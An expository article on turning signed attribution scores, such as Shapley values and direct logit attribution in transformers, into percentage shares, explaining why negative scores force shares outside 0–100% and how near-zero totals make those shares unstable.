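# Turning signed attribution scores into shares that sum to one

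## Signed attribution scores and the idea of a share

An attribution method takes one output of a machine-learning model and divides it among the parts that produced it. These parts may be pieces of the input, such as the words of a sentence or the columns of a table, or pieces of the model itself. Each part i receives a signed attribution score a_i, which is positive if the part raised the output and negative if it lowered it. Readers often want percentages instead, because "this word accounts for 40% of the prediction" is easier to understand than "this word scored +1.7". Turning scores into percentages means dividing by a total. When some scores are negative, there are several possible totals, and they give different percentages.

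### Completeness and the reference value

A method has the property of completeness if its scores add up exactly to the output minus a reference value:

a_1 + a_2 + … + a_n = f(x) − f(x′)

Here f(x) is the model's output for the input x, and the reference value f(x′) is its output for some neutral input x′. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods by Sarpong and Commey (2026), lists the usual choices of x′: a vector of zeros, the average of the data, a random training example, or something suited to the type of data, such as a blurred copy of an image. They regard completeness, also called efficiency, local accuracy or summation-to-delta, as the closest thing the field has to a common target.

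The scores therefore divide the difference between the prediction and a reference value. Suppose a model predicts a price of 230,000 for a house and its average prediction is 200,000. With the average as the reference value, the scores add up to 30,000. A feature with a third of that total explains 10,000 of the price, but readers could take "33% of the prediction" to mean a third of the full 230,000.

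### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the widely used SHAP method on it, with input features as the players. The calculation starts with no features present, so that the output equals the reference value. Features then enter one at a time, and each is credited with the change in the output at the moment it enters. The Shapley value of a feature is its average credit over all possible orders of entry. If v(S) is the output when only the features in the set S are present, the average works out as

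a_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out feature i. The factor in front is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order.

*ESENSC* (Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a two-player game in which the output is 0 with neither player, −3 with player 1 alone, 2 with player 2 alone and 1 with both. If player 1 enters first, player 1 changes the output by −3 and player 2 then changes it by +4. If player 2 enters first, player 2 changes the output by +2 and player 1 then changes it by −1. Averaging each player's changes over the two orders gives player 1 a score of −2 and player 2 a score of +3. The scores add up to 1, which is the output with both players minus the output with neither.

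Completeness holds in general for the same reason. In any single order, the steps go from the reference value to the full output, so they sum to the difference between the two. Averaging over orders doesn't change that sum. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) proves the result by counting instead. The output for every intermediate set appears with equal positive and negative weight and cancels, leaving only the full output and the reference value.

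Shapley showed that no other rule combines completeness with three further properties: interchangeable players score the same, a player who never changes anything scores zero, and the scores are linear in the game. The theorem does not define what it means for a feature to be absent, and most models cannot run on an input with a missing feature. Lundberg and Lee average over the data in place of absent features, so the reference value is the model's average output. The scores depend on this choice. Sarpong and Commey take the model f = x_1 · x_2 at the input (1, 1), where the output is 1. Each feature scores ½ against the reference (0, 0), and the scores are 0 and 1 against (1, 0), where the first feature already has its final value. Both sets of scores are complete, but they compare the input with different references.

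### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution scores the inner parts of a language model using a sum that takes less computation. A transformer, the design behind current language models, processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words). It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, as a candidate for the next position, and a function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Inside the model, each component adds a vector to a running total called the residual stream. The components are attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions to the current one, and MLP layers, which transform the information at a single position. The model computes a token's logit by normalising the final total and projecting it onto a direction specific to that token. The projection of a sum is the sum of the projections, so the logit splits into one term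 per component, and these terms are the scores.

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, write the score of component k for token t as the inner product of c_k, the vector that the component added, with

d_t = (w / σ) ⊙ (W_U[t] − W̄_U)

In this expression, W_U[t] is the token's output direction, W̄_U is the average of those directions over the whole vocabulary, and w and σ are the weight and scale of the final normalisation. Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so a component that raises every logit equally changes no probability. Subtracting the average direction removes this shared effect and makes the average logit over all tokens the reference value. To compare two candidates, researchers subtract the rival token's direction instead, and the scores then sum to the candidate's logit minus the rival's.

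Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, checked the sum against the models' output. They gave small language models a dozen sentences with invented labels, followed by a new sentence to label, and split the correct label's lead over the wrong one into component terms. The terms summed to the lead with a mean error of 0.045 nats in one model and 0.048 in another. A nat is a unit of log-odds, and a lead of 2 nats makes the correct label about seven times as likely as the wrong one. In the first model, Qwen3-4B, the average lead was +0.68. Attention heads in the last six layers contributed +0.66, those in the nine layers before them contributed +0.14, and the late MLP layers contributed −0.11.

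The scores add up to the whole logit only if they cover every component that contributes to it. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) splits the logit much more finely, into single MLP units and single channels of attention heads, but leaves out the embeddings, the vectors that the residual stream starts with. Its scores therefore add up to the logit minus the embeddings' contribution.

The second limit on exactness comes from the scale σ, which depends on all the components together but which direct logit attribution holds at its value from that run. The scores correctly account for that run, but deleting a component changes σ and therefore every other term. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that, across the attention heads of an ordinary model, the scores differed from the direct effect of removing a head by an average of 49% of that effect's size.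 The error was zero in a version of the model retrained to work without normalisation.

### Where negative scores come from

Many inputs contain evidence against the output. *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026) applies SHAP to a model that judges whether a retrieved document is relevant to a question. When the document is relevant, the names of people or things that appear in both receive the largest positive scores. When it is irrelevant, the name in the question receives a strongly negative score. These results come from nine selected cases, which illustrate the pattern but don't show how common it is. Components inside a model can also contribute both for and against an output. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) examines a transformer that fills a grid with digits, in which one attention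 head lowers the logit of any digit already present in a column and raises the logits of the missing digits.

Using an average as the reference value makes negative scores unavoidable. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that the score of feature i is w_i (x_i − E[x_i]), its weight times the difference between its value and its average. This score averages to zero over the whole dataset, so any feature that varies and has a non-zero weight must score below zero on some inputs. Hiraki and colleagues observe that mixed signs are unusual in traditional cooperative games but arise naturally in explaining models, where the total can also be negative.

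Some components of language models regularly push a candidate down. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied one such attention head in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. After the words "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love", which is already in the text. The head attends to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". McDougall and colleagues calculated from the head's weights that, for 85% of the vocabulary, attending to a token puts that token among the ten whose logits fall most. Gao and Gao found twenty-four heads in Qwen3-4B that push down the label seen most recently. Switching them off together raised the correct label's lead by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 for twenty-four random heads.

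A negative score does not necessarily mean that a component harms the prediction, because the sign depends on which output is being scored. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studies sentences where a model must name one person and avoid repeating another. In models of 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, it identifies the head that does most to favor the correct name over the repeated one. These heads score −6.22, −2.10 and −7.27 on the logit of the repeated name, so they help by lowering that logit.

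A negative score does not always mean that a part's function is suppression. Oskin searched for components that suppress a specific rival token, using pairs of contexts that end in the same four tokens but lead to different predictions. The losing token still had a positive net score in at least 95% of the pairs, and the negative scores against it were no different from those against any other token. McDougall and colleagues have good evidence that their one head suppresses tokens, both from its weights and from experiments that disable it. A negative score alone is much weaker evidence because it gives only the direction in which a part pushed in that instance.

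### A running example

Four parts, such as four words in a film review, might have the scores +6, +3, −4 and −1. The first two words raise a model's estimate that the review is favourable, and the other two lower it. Five quantities describe this set of scores.

| Quantity | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Positive mass, P | sum of the positive scores | 6 + 3 = 9 |
| Negative mass, N | sum of the sizes of the negative scores | 4 + 1 = 5 |
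| Net total, T | P − N | 4 |
| Gross total, G | P + N | 14 |
| Retained fraction, r | size of T divided by G | 4/14 ≈ 0.29 |

By completeness, the output lies 4 units above the reference value. The positive scores sum to 9 and the negative scores to −5, so their absolute values total 14. Of those 14 units, 10 cancel, 5 positive against 5 negative. The retained fraction r is the fraction of the total that remains after cancelling, here 4/14. It equals 1 when all scores have the same sign and approaches 0 when the positive and negative totals almost balance.

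The value of r depends on how finely the model or input is divided into parts. Merging the parts scoring +6 and −4 into one part scoring +2 changes the scores to +2, +3 and −1. T is still 4, but G falls to 6 and r rises to 0.67. Merging can never lower r, because it leaves T unchanged and cannot raise G. The three groups of layers in Gao and Gao's decomposition give r ≈ 0.76, and that figure leaves out any cancellation between heads within a group.

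### What people use shares for

Raw scores are in the units of the output, which vary, so the importance of a score depends on the total. A score of +3 is three quarters of a total of 4 but less than 1% of a total of 400. Scores from different methods are even harder to compare. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a comparison of attribution methods on image models, rescales every set of scores before evaluation because the methods produce numbers of vastly different sizes. Chen and colleagues compare four methods on the same sentences by stating each token's score as a percentage of a total. Shares are also useful when attributions are compared with data that are already shares. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) compares attributions over the regions of an image with records of where people looked, so the attributions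 have to form a distribution.

Shares also summarize results concisely. Gao and Gao report that fourteen heads account for half of the change in the answer when the correct label switches, and Oskin reports that fifty-three components account for ninety percent of a typical prediction. Some percentages are fractions of a total other than a sum of scores. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) attributes less than 15% of "total logit variance" to attention heads, and variance, unlike a sum of signed scores, cannot be negative.

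### Four expectations

A reader who sees "x% of the prediction came from y" will assume several things about x without being told. In this section, s_i denotes the share of part i.

- **Range.** Every share lies between 0 and 1.
- **Sum.** The shares of all the parts add up to 1.
- **Proportionality.** A part with twice the score has twice the share. In symbols, s_i = c · a_i, with the same constant c for every part.
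- **Merging.** If several parts become one part whose score is the sum of theirs, its share is the sum of their shares.

*A Characterized Softmax for Distributing Standing Across Multiple Affiliations* (Riday, Shajalal and Stevens, 2026) adopts the first two as conditions on any valid answer to a related problem, how to divide a member's standing among the groups it belongs to. Its range condition is slightly stricter, since it rules out a share of exactly 0. Proportionality ties the shares to the scores; without it, equal shares for everyone would be acceptable. Merging lets a reader add up the shares of the words in a sentence and call the total the sentence's share.

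When every score is positive, exactly one rule meets all four expectations. Proportionality requires s_i = c · a_i. The shares then sum to c · T, which must equal 1, so c = 1/T and s_i = a_i / T. Every share lies between 0 and 1 because each score is positive and no larger than the total. A merged group has the score a_i + a_j and therefore the share (a_i + a_j) / T, the sum of the two separate shares.

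If the minus signs in the running example were plus signs, the scores would be 6, 3, 4 and 1, with a total of 14. The shares would be 43%, 21%, 29% and 7%, and the first two parts together would have 9/14, or 64%. P, T and G would all be 14, so there would be no need to specify which one a percentage refers to. With the minus signs restored, P is 9, T is 4 and G is 14, and no rule can meet all four expectations.

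## Dividing by the net total: negative shares and shares above one

The most direct option is to keep the rule that works for positive scores and divide every score by the net total T. The result, a_i / T, is the part's net share. In the running example T is 4, so the four net shares are

6/4 = 150%, 3/4 = 75%, −4/4 = −100%, −1/4 = −25%

These shares sum to 100%, and a part with twice the score still has twice the share. Merging parts also adds their shares. If the parts scoring +6 and −4 become one part scoring +2, its share is 50%, which equals 150% − 100%. The only expectation that fails is that every share lies between 0 and 1, since one share is above 1 and two are below 0.

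### How far the shares leave the range

Suppose T is positive. The positive parts together hold P/T, and because P = T + N,

P/T = 1 + N/T

The positive parts' combined share exceeds 1 whenever any score is negative. The negative parts' combined share is −N/T, which brings the sum back to 1. In the running example, the two combined shares are 225% and −125%.

Positive shares can sum to more than 100% even when each one is below 100%. For example, scores of +3, +3 and −1 have a net total of 5, so their net shares are 60%, 60% and −20%. The two positive shares sum to 120%.

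The absolute values of the net shares sum to (P + N) / |T| = G / |T| = 1/r, which is 3.5 in the running example, where r = 4/14. The retained fraction r also determines the total share of each group. When T is positive, the shares of the positive parts sum to (1/r + 1)/2 and those of the negative parts sum to −(1/r − 1)/2. These totals are 150% and −50% at r = 0.5, and 550% and −450% at r = 0.1. Both totals grow in size without limit as r approaches zero.

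When positive and negative scores cancel only a little, net shares stay close to what readers expect. For example, Gao and Gao's three groups of layers, with r ≈ 0.76, have net shares of about 96%, 20% and −16%.

### Negative totals

When the output lies below the reference value, T is negative, and dividing by it reverses every sign. If the running example's scores were −6, −3, +4 and +1, T would be −4, and the net shares would again be 150%, 75%, −100% and −25%. The two parts that raised the output would have the negative shares.

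These figures are correct as shares of a fall in the output. The first part accounts for 150% of the fall, and the third part raised the output by as much as it fell overall. But a reader who sees only the percentages cannot tell whether the output rose or fell, because reversing the sign of every score leaves the net shares unchanged, since (−a_i)/(−T) = a_i/T. Net shares therefore fail a sanity check that Riday and colleagues propose for sharing rules, which is that reversing the sign of every input should generally change the result.

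Averaging net shares over several inputs can therefore be misleading. Suppose a part scores +2 on two inputs, one with T = 4 and the other with T = −4. Its net shares are 50% and −50%, which average to zero, although the part raised the output by 2 both times. Averaging the scores before dividing would avoid this cancellation.

Hiraki and colleagues describe a related failure, which they call the order-reversal problem. They consider a rule that measures each feature's separate effect on the output and divides the total change in proportion to those effects. In the two-player game from the previous section, the separate effects of −3 and +2 sum to −1, so the net shares are 300% and −200%. Applied to the actual change of +1, these shares give +3 to player 1, who lowers the output, and −2 to player 2, who raises it. The Shapley values, −2 and +3, have the right signs.

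The reversal happens because the rule uses two totals with opposite signs. Complete scores have only one total, and multiplying a net share by that total returns the original score. Hiraki and colleagues repair the rule by switching to another formula whenever the two totals have opposite signs. In their experiments on tabular data, proportional rules of this type were unstable and differed widely from exact SHAP values.

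### The total depends on the output being explained

Completeness gives T = f(x) − f(x′), so the sign of T depends on the reference value and on the output that f measures. The house with a predicted price of 230,000 has T = +30,000 against the average but T = −20,000 against a neighbouring house with a predicted price of 250,000.

Suppose a researcher explains a candidate word's lead over its rival, then explains the rival's lead over the candidate. Every score changes sign, but so does the total, so the net shares are identical. A share of 150% therefore means little unless the researcher also states which word's lead the scores explain, and over which other word.

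Logits cause a further difficulty because softmax ignores any shift common to all of them, so the raw value of one logit includes an arbitrary offset. This offset mattered when Chen and colleagues tested AttnLRP, a method that redistributes a number at a transformer's output backwards, layer by layer, to the input tokens. The token scores sum to that number, so T is whatever number the researcher starts from. In GPT-2, the raw logit of the target token is around −100, and when Chen and colleagues started from it, the scores had a negative sum on 99.5% of examples.

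They then checked whether the scores ranked the tokens correctly. Their test blanks out the input tokens one at a time, first from the highest score down and then from the lowest score up, and records the target's probability after each step. If the ranking is good, the probability falls faster in the first order. The result is the percentage of sentences where this happens, which is about 50% for random rankings. With the raw logit, AttnLRP got only 6%, which means it had ranked the tokens nearly in reverse.

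Subtracting the average logit over the whole vocabulary from the target's logit fixes this. Chen and colleagues use the same centring to score components.

| | Part A | Part B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the target's logit | −90 | −10 | −100 |
| Contribution to the average logit | −105 | −5 | −110 |
| Contribution to the centred logit | +15 | −5 | +10 |
| Net share of the raw logit | 90% | 10% | 100% |
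| Net share of the centred logit | 150% | −50% | 100% |

Part A lowers the target's logit by 90 but lowers the average logit by 105, so it favours the target, and its raw score has the wrong sign for anyone interested in the prediction. Part B lowers the target's logit by more than it lowers the average, so it works against the target. Part B's share is 10% of the raw logit and −50% of the centred logit.

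AttnLRP scored 99% on a set of 300 sentences when applied to the centred logit. Explaining the difference between the target token's logit and a rival token's logit also removes the offset common to both.

Dividing by T would have hidden the original fault. Dividing by a negative total reverses the ranking a second time, which swaps the two orders in the test, so net shares of the raw logit would have scored about 94%. The target tokens in this test were the model's top predictions, so their centred logits are positive, and dividing by a positive total keeps the tokens in the same order.

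### No shared denominator can remove the negative shares

Riday and colleagues proved that replacing T with another denominator cannot prevent negative shares. They study a player's standing in several groups, such as a legislator's in several committees. For each pair of players, they take the value the two create together and subtract what each creates alone. The result is positive if the players help each other and negative if they duplicate each other's work. For each group, they add up a player's results with all the other members to get one signed number. The task is to turn these numbers into shares.

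The proof uses only the signs of the numbers, so it applies unchanged to attribution scores. Suppose a rule gives every part the share a_i / h, where h is a single number calculated in any way from all the scores, and suppose one score is positive and another is negative.

- The positive score has a non-negative share only if h is positive.
- The negative score has a non-negative share only if h is negative.

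A shared denominator cannot be both positive and negative, so when the scores have mixed signs, at least one share must be negative. This is true whether the denominator is T, G, the largest score, the standard deviation or any other shared number. Range and proportionality are therefore incompatible for mixed signs, because proportionality requires s_i = c · a_i, which is division by the shared number 1/c.

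The proof does not cover rules that change the scores before dividing. Riday and colleagues themselves use such a rule, a softmax, which replaces each score with an exponential that is always positive.

### Merging leads back to the net total

A separate argument assumes a rule that calculates shares from the scores alone, makes them sum to 1, and satisfies the merging expectation. If we merge all the parts except any one part i, the merged part has the score T − a_i. Its share is the sum of the shares of the parts we merged, 1 − s_i, so part i keeps the share s_i. Only the scores a_i and T − a_i remain, so s_i can depend only on a_i and T. For a fixed T, we can write s_i as g(a_i).

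Now take three parts that score a, b and T − a − b. Merging the first two gives

g(a + b) = g(a) + g(b)

for any numbers a and b. Setting both to zero gives g(0) = 0, and setting b = −a gives g(−a) = −g(a). This second result is why negative shares are so hard to avoid. Two parts with scores of +6 and −6 merge into a part with a score of zero and a share of zero, so their separate shares must cancel as well.

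We can now show that g is a straight line. Adding k copies of a gives g(ka) = k · g(a), and replacing a with a/k gives g(a/k) = g(a)/k. The share is therefore proportional to the score for every fraction. If small changes in a score cause only small changes in its share, the same holds for all other numbers, so g(a) = c · a. Merging all the parts leaves one part with a score of T and a share of 1, so c = 1/T and the share of part i is a_i / T.

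Riday and colleagues instead use the same equation to show that the only reasonable way to combine a player's interactions into one number per group is to add them. They also need continuity, the condition that small changes in the inputs cause only small changes in the result, because without it the equation has erratic solutions that no one would want to use.

Economists reached a similar result for bankruptcy, where creditors together claim more than the estate contains. According to *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (2026), O'Neill showed in 1982 that proportional division is the only rule that meets five conditions. The main one is that merging or splitting claims never changes the total award. The others are symmetry, continuity, full use of the estate and indifference to claimants who are owed nothing.

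*Bi-Compositional Division Rules* (2026) shows how other rules fail, using an example in which two claims of 1 merge into a claim of 2. Suppose the estate contains 2 and a third creditor also claims 2. A rule that pays everyone equally, up to the size of the claim, gives each of the three creditors 2/3. If the first two merge their claims, the merged claim and the third claim receive 1 each. A creditor with a claim of 2 can therefore gain by splitting it into two claims of 1, which receive 4/3 in total. Proportional division pays the first two creditors ½ each before the merger and 1 together after it, and pays the third creditor 1 either way. Bankruptcy claims are never negative, so the proportional rule also keeps every share between 0 and 1.

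A language model might split the word that scores +3 in the running example into two tokens that score +5 and −2. Their net shares are 125% and −50%, which sum to the whole word's 75% share. Under a rule without merging, the word's share could depend on how the model splits it.

Any rule that keeps all shares between 0 and 1 loses proportionality, and also loses either merging or the single sum of 1. The main alternatives preserve different properties. Absolute shares divide the size of each score by G. Split shares divide the positive scores by P and the negative scores by −N. Clipping sets negative scores to zero before dividing, and shifting adds a constant to every score to make them all positive.

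| Rule | Range | Sum | Proportionality | Merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net shares | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Absolute shares | yes | yes | for sizes only | for parts with the same sign |
| Split shares | yes | 1 for each sign | within each sign | for parts with the same sign |
| Clipping | yes | yes | for positive parts | for parts with the same sign |
| Shifting, softmax | yes | yes | no | no |

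### What a share of 150% means

Net shares can be defended because a share of 150% correctly describes a part whose effect other parts partly undid. The same arithmetic applies in climate science, because greenhouse gases warm the planet while aerosols, small particles from pollution, cool it. Using the central estimates of Gillett and colleagues (2021), Skeptical Science attributes 135% of the observed warming to greenhouse gases, −38% to aerosols and 3% to natural causes. Greenhouse gases account for about 1.54°C of warming and aerosols for 0.44°C of cooling. Carbon Brief's *Why scientists think 100% of global warming is due to humans* expresses the greenhouse gas share in words, saying that greenhouse gases alone would have caused about a third more warming than has occurred.

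This defence is strongest when each part's effect is the same with or without the others. Carbon Brief examined each climate factor in isolation and found that the combined effects almost perfectly match long-term temperature changes. Attribution scores, however, can include interactions between parts. In the two-player game above, player 2 has a Shapley value of +3 out of a total of 1, a net share of 300%. On its own, player 2 changes the output by only 2, or 200% of the total. Its Shapley value also includes part of its interaction with player 1, so it would be wrong to say that player 2 alone would have produced three times the total change.

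The main objection is that people read a share as a portion of a whole, especially when they see it without the other shares. Nelson (2011), in *Wisconsin Republican Party says more than half the nation's job growth*, rated false a claim that over half of US job growth in June 2011 came from Wisconsin. The state had gained 9,500 private-sector jobs, and the national net gain was 18,000. But Texas had gained 32,000 jobs, so by the same calculation it would account for almost twice the country's total.

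Part of the problem was that the state and national figures came from separate surveys, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics warns against combining. In attribution terms, the scores were not complete, because the state figures summed to 64,900 and not to the national figure. Dividing by 64,900 instead gives Texas a net share of 49%, California 44% and Minnesota 20%. These three shares still add up to 114%, because other states lost jobs. "Nearly half of all job growth came from Texas" would be correct as a net share, but most readers would conclude that the other states together gained only slightly more than Texas did.

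Net shares can also mislead when they are between 0 and 1. The Boston Globe's book review *'How Not to Be Wrong' by Jordan Ellenberg* describes a claim from the 2012 US presidential campaign that women accounted for 92.3% of the jobs lost under President Obama. The figure was women's net losses divided by everyone's net losses. Men had lost twice as many jobs as women, but had regained most of them by the end of the period. The calculation was correct, but readers could not tell from the result that large gains and losses had cancelled.

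Merging parts can also hide cancellation between attribution scores. If the parts scoring +6 and −4 become one group and the parts scoring +3 and −1 become another, each group scores +2 and has a net share of 50%. Both shares are between 0 and 100%, but 10 of the original 14 units of absolute score have cancelled inside the groups. Shares within this range therefore don't rule out cancellation within the parts, although a share outside it proves that some scores have opposite signs.

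A negative share is hard to interpret, and when shares determine payments, it also implies a negative payment. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, propose paying the owners of training data for each work that a model generates. They calculate a Shapley value for each owner from the probability that models trained on different combinations of the data would generate the same work. Each owner's royalty share is that value divided by the sum of all the owners' values, so it is a net share.

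Some of these values are negative. When Wang and colleagues scored five collections of training text on a medical abstract, EuroParl, which has much foreign-language content, had a negative value because it made the abstract less likely. If the four scores in the running example belonged to four owners and a user paid one dollar, the first two owners would receive $1.50 and $0.75 under net shares, and the other two would owe $1.00 and $0.25. Wang and colleagues avoid charging owners by replacing negative values with zero in both the numerator and the denominator.

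An explanation involves no payments, so its author can also leave the scores in their original units. A newer chart from Skeptical Science shows each cause of temperature change from 1850 to 2024 in degrees. Carbon dioxide added about 1.1°C, methane 0.3°C, other greenhouse gases 0.3°C and other human factors 0.2°C, while aerosols took away about 0.6°C. The bars step up or down from one cause to the next, so readers can see the cooling and the warming it offset.

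## When the net total is close to zero

To see how net shares behave as the positive and negative scores come close to cancelling, suppose the first three scores in the running example stay at +6, +3 and −4 while the last falls from −1 to −7.

| Last score | Net total, T | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 4 | 150% | 75% | −100% | −25% |
| −3 | 2 | 300% | 150% | −200% | −150% |
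| −4.9 | 0.1 | 6,000% | 3,000% | −4,000% | −4,900% |
| −5 | 0 | undefined | undefined | undefined | undefined |
| −5.1 | −0.1 | −6,000% | −3,000% | 4,000% | 5,100% |
| −7 | −2 | −300% | −150% | 200% | 350% |

Changing −4.9 to −5.1 moves the output from 0.1 above the reference value to 0.1 below it. Part 1's score is +6 in both cases, but its share changes from 6,000% to −6,000%.

The shares stay proportional to the scores even when the total is close to zero, so a reader can still compare the parts of one input with each other. But it makes little sense to compare a share of 6,000% on one input with a share of 150% on another.

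Small totals are common. When the reference value is the average prediction, T is close to zero for every input with a near-average prediction. For example, if a house has a predicted price of 200,100 and the average is 200,000, its large garden might add 40,000 while its noisy road takes away 39,900. The garden's net share is then 40,000%. When the scores explain one word's lead over another, T is close to zero whenever the model rates the two words about equally likely, and these cases are often the ones that need explaining.

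### How sensitive each share is

Calculus gives the effect of a small change in one score on any share. Differentiating s_i = a_i / T with respect to the score of part j gives

ds_i / da_j = ([i = j] − s_i) / T

where [i = j] is 1 if i and j are the same part and 0 otherwise. Raising any score raises the total, which scales down every share in proportion to its size. The term −s_i captures this effect. Raising part i's own score also increases the numerator of its share, which adds the 1.

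In the original example, T is 4 and part 1's share is 1.5, so raising the last score by 0.1 lowers that share by about 0.1 × 1.5/4, or 4 percentage points. When the last score is −4.9, the same formula gives a slope of −60/0.1 = −600. A change of 0.001 in the last score, too small to appear in a table with two decimal places, then moves part 1's share by about 60 percentage points. Because s_i = a_i / T, the slope with respect to another part's score is −a_i / T², so halving the total makes each share four times as sensitive.

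If T is positive and s_i is greater than 1, the factor 1 − s_i in the formula is negative, so raising a part's score lowers its own share. For example, raising part 1's score from 6 to 7 lowers its share from 150% to 7/5 = 140%, because the score grows by 17% while the total grows by 25%. A researcher tracking a component's net share during training could therefore see the share fall as the component's contribution rises.

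### Errors in the scores

Many attribution scores are estimates. An exact Shapley value requires the model's output for every set of features, and 30 features form more than a billion sets. Programs therefore often randomly sample sets or orders of entry and average the credits over the sample.

Suppose the true scores are +6, +3, −4 and −4.9, which sum to 0.1, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.25, meaning that it typically misses the true score by about that much. If the errors are independent, their variances add, so the estimated total has a standard error of √(4 × 0.25²) = 0.5. If the errors are also normally distributed, the estimated total is negative in 42% of runs, and two runs of the same method on the same model and input would give totals with opposite signs almost half the time.

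Completeness makes it possible to remove the error from the denominator. If the model can run on the reference input, two runs give T exactly. Crediting all the features in every sampled order also works, because the estimated scores then sum to T. The numerators are still uncertain, however, and dividing by a small total magnifies their errors. When T is 0.1, an error of 0.25 in a score becomes an error of 250 percentage points in the share.

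The reference value may also be an estimate. A researcher who wants to compare a house with the market average might average the predictions for a sample of 100 houses. If individual predictions have a standard deviation of 50,000, this average has a standard error of 50,000/√100 = 5,000. If a house's predicted price is 3,000 above the sample average, the researcher can't tell whether the true total is positive or negative, so the sign of every net share is in doubt.

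### Why repeating the estimate may not help

Averaging many estimates, the usual way to reduce noise, can fail for ratios, because a ratio whose denominator can be arbitrarily close to zero may not have a finite mean.

Suppose that part 1's score stays at 6 and that the estimated totals are spread smoothly across zero. Totals between 0.001 and 0.01 are about a tenth as common as totals between 0.01 and 0.1, but they produce shares ten times as large. Both ranges therefore add about the same amount to the mean. The range from 0.0001 to 0.001 adds that amount again, and so does every smaller range. If h is the density of the estimated totals near zero, the contribution of totals between ε and some small number t₀ is roughly

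∫ (6h / t) dt = 6h · ln(t₀ / ε)

which grows without limit as ε approaches zero. Totals just below zero add an infinite negative amount in the same way, so the mean is undefined.

The average estimated share over any set of runs is finite, but it doesn't converge as runs are added, because one more run with a total very close to zero can outweigh all the others, however many there are. The median does converge, though not necessarily to the true share. In the example with a true total of 0.1 and a standard error of 0.5, part 1's true share is 6,000%, but its median estimated share is about 750%. When the true total is many standard errors from zero, near-zero estimates are so rare that the average is stable in practice.

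### Confidence intervals without ends

A confidence interval is a range of values compatible with an estimate, usually at the 95% level. *Effect Size Measures for Mediation Models* (Preacher and Kelley, 2011) describes two classical ways to calculate a confidence interval for a ratio. The delta method treats the ratio as a straight line near the estimate, which works well only if the denominator is large compared with its error. Fieller's method avoids this approximation by testing every possible value of the ratio.

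To see how Fieller's method works, let ρ be a candidate for the true share a/T. If ρ is correct, then a − ρT is zero, and its estimate should differ from zero only by chance. The method keeps every ρ for which the estimate is within z standard errors of zero:

(a − ρT)² ≤ z² (σ_a² − 2ρσ_aT + ρ²σ_T²)

Here a and T are the estimates, σ_a and σ_T are their standard errors, σ_aT is their covariance, and z is about 2 for a 95% interval. After collecting terms, the coefficient of ρ² is T² − z²σ_T². If T is more than z standard errors from zero, this coefficient is positive and the accepted values lie between two limits. If T is closer to zero, the coefficient is negative, and either the accepted values lie outside two limits or every number is accepted.

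With the standard errors from above, 0.25 for each score and 0.5 for the total, part 1 has these intervals:

| Estimated total | Estimated share | Fieller interval, z = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 150% | 123% to 193% |
| 0.1 | 6,000% | below −637% or above 567% |

The second interval is unbounded in both directions and has a gap in the middle. This is reasonable because part 1's score is close to 6 and the total is probably between −0.9 and 1.1. Dividing the score by the total must therefore give a number far from zero, but it could have either sign and there is no limit to its size. If another part had an estimated score of 0.1 with the same standard error, its interval would include every number, since both its score and the total could be zero.

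In the second case, the delta method gives a finite interval, from about −54,000% to 66,000%. That interval includes 0% and 100%, which are very unlikely given the estimates, and excludes even larger shares that are consistent with them. An unbounded interval is less convenient to publish but describes the uncertainty more accurately.

### Averaging over inputs

To measure a part's contribution over a whole dataset, a researcher can average its shares or divide its average score by the average total. These two calculations can give very different answers. Suppose a part scores +1 on each of three inputs, and the totals are 4, 5 and either 0.02 or −0.02.

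| Third total | Three net shares | Average of the shares | Average score / average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 25%, 20%, 5,000% | 1,682% | 33.3% |
| −0.02 | 25%, 20%, −5,000% | −1,652% | 33.4% |

The third input alone determines the average of the shares, even though the output hardly differs from the reference value there. Dividing the averages is much more stable because it weights each share by its total:

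Σ a_k / Σ T_k = Σ (T_k / Σ T_k) · s_k

Here k runs over the inputs, and on input k the part's score is a_k, the total is T_k and the part's share is s_k. The third input's very large share is offset by its small weight of 0.02/9.02, or 0.2%. The net shares of Gao and Gao's three groups of layers are weighted this way, because they come from contributions averaged over prompts.

The average of the shares is meant to describe a typical input, while the ratio of averages describes the combined change in the output over all inputs. For describing a typical input, the median share, here 25% or 20%, is safer than the average share.

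Dividing averages fails when the totals cancel. If the reference value is the average output over a dataset, the totals for that dataset average zero, and the ratio is undefined. The method works best when the totals share a sign, as they do when each total is the model's score for its top prediction minus its score for a rival. A researcher who uses an average as the reference value could restrict the calculation to inputs with clearly positive totals, such as houses priced well above the average.

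### Evidence from the proportion mediated

Statisticians have studied the same ratio for decades in mediation analysis, which divides a cause's effect on an outcome among the routes it takes. *The Decomposition of Effects in Path Analysis* (Alwin and Hauser, 1975) uses data on American men to divide the effect of a father's occupational status on his son's income. It attributes 48% of the effect to the son's education, a further 24% to the son's own occupation, and the remaining 28% to neither. All three effects have the same sign, so these net shares behave like ordinary percentages. The shares also don't depend on the units of income or status, which makes them attractive for comparing populations.

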